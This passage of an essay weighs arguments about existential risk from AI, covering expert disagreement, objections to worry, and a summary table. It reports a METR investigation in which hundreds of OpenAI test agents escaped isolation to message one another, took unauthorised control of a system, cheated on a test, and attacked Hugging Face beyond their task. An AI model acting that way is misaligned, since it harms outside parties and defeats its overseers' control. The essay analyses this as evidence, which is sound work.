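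In practice they only partly share the assumption. Keeping dangerous knowledge from criminals is a different task from detecting a deceptive AI, and a society could be good at one and bad at the other. But intense competition could make developers careless about both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the test's scoring system. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was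 outside their task.

This is most relevant to the assumption about goals. The agents spent days inventing ways to cheat and dividing up the work, and some ruined their own chances of passing to help the group. That behavior is hard to explain as a set of fixed responses. Their aim of passing a test was also short-term, yet it led to an attack on another company, so the example of the chess player is less reassuring than it seems.

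The attack is also slightly relevant to whether capability brings power. If human power comes mostly from cooperation, it matters that AI agents can cooperate too. METR believes this group achieved things that even long-running single agents probably couldn't have.

The evidence about correction is mixed. In early July, OpenAI paused some tests after finding that agents had gained unauthorised control of an internal system. It replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. But Hugging Face did cut off the attackers on 13 July.

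The attack provides little evidence for Grace's second and third steps. An agent can cheat on a test without wanting an outcome as bad as extinction, and it can break into one company without being able to overpower humanity. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced their behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

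About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and they were reading the same messages, so the 700 attackers don't amount to 700 separate pieces of evidence. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, which isn't surprising for nearly identical systems in the same situation.

METR's analysis also has a shared weakness, because it relied heavily on the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

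### Does expert opinion add anything?

An expert's worry is separate evidence only if the expert knows something that the arguments leave out, or can judge them better than the listener can. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Of 1,943 conclusions, only 6.1% drew on more than one chain of reasoning. On existential risk, twelve pessimistic speakers relied on the same idea, that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals with no place for humans. For someone who has already considered that idea, the twelfth speaker adds little. (The guests may have had other reasons that didn't come up in conversation.)

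Koçak and colleagues found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. If these were independent judgements, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 19 would favour pessimism by a likelihood ratio of more than 2,000. The count doesn't justify that much confidence, because it depends on who appeared on a podcast and some guests contributed more than one conclusion.

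The two sides also disagreed little about current facts, which made up 39% of their premises but only 19% of their basic disagreements. About two-thirds of those disagreements were about causes and forecasts. So most of the disagreement is about how AI will develop, rather than the result of one side knowing facts that the other lacks, and experts don't agree on that either. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, differ so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about the risk.

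Expert opinion adds most when experts have seen evidence that other people can't. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the investigators had read many more. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the attack a major warning shot. That opinion may reflect details the public doesn't have, but it concerns the same attack as METR's report, so we shouldn't count it as evidence of a second attack.

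### Do the doubts share assumptions too?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI. One, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased systems and loss of privacy. Four observations seem to support it: investment in AI has grown, technology executives dominate the policy debate, companies talk about future risks, and politicians legislate for them. But all four support the argument only on the assumptions that talk of extinction caused them and that attention to one problem reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either assumption. The release of ChatGPT, for instance, could explain both the investment and the worry. Even if the distraction argument were right, it wouldn't show that the risk is small.

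The argument from human frailty is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human error or malice, so reducing those would be enough. The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to prevent a disaster. They can refuse to build superintelligent AI, deny it resources, stop short of a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons, or shut it down. Both arguments assume that people can recognise a danger and act in time. They are also in tension, because the more prone people are to error, the less we can rely on them at the checkpoints.

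If each of the five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time. But Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI could get around the four that come after it is built. If those four always work or fail together, the figure falls to 75%. This objection assumes an AI far better than people at almost everything, so it is weaker for less capable systems.

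In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the case for worry. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, although in their own tests expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They mainly doubt that more capable AI will change society quickly, because people and organisations change slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued against treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Both works develop the same line of doubt, so they shouldn't count as two independent arguments.

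This doubt and Grace's point about the Stone Age genius both assume that capability brings power only through the rest of society. That assumption is more reassuring about people who follow rules than about those who don't. A drug company has to wait for clinical trials, but a terrorist doesn't, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait for permission. Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that AI is safe, and they want many kinds of defence, of which they consider the resilience of society the most neglected.

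Grace also objects that the argument from goal-directed systems proves too much, because it seems to apply to corporations. They can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that differ from society's, but they haven't destroyed humanity. Someone who replies that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, must then explain why people couldn't restrain AI as well, so the assumption about correction needs its own defence.

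Grace's argument needs all three of its steps, so it fails if any one of them is wrong. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to think it overwhelmingly likely. But a doubt about one step has less effect on reasons for worry that don't use that step. For example, if someone proved that AI will never have long-term goals, most of the worry about misuse would remain.

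| | AI becomes much more capable | AI pursues goals over long periods | People fail to correct problems | Capability brings power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for worry** | | | | |
| Goal-directed systems | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Self-improvement | Supported, if gains don't shrink | Not needed | Needed for harm | Needed for harm |
| Incidents | Needed for a catastrophe | Supported over several days | Mixed evidence | Slightly supported |
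| Misuse and competition | Partly needed | Not needed | Needed | Partly needed |
| Expert opinion | Depends on the experts' arguments | Depends on the experts' arguments | Depends on the experts' arguments | Depends on the experts' arguments |
| **Doubts** | | | | |
| Distraction | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Human frailty | Not addressed | Not addressed | Denied | Not addressed |
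| Checkpoints | Accepted for the sake of argument | Accepted for the sake of argument | Denied | Denied unless people allow it |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Accepted | Not addressed | Seen as a reason for more defences | Accepted, but only slowly |
| Comparison with corporations | Accepted | Accepted | Questioned | Questioned |
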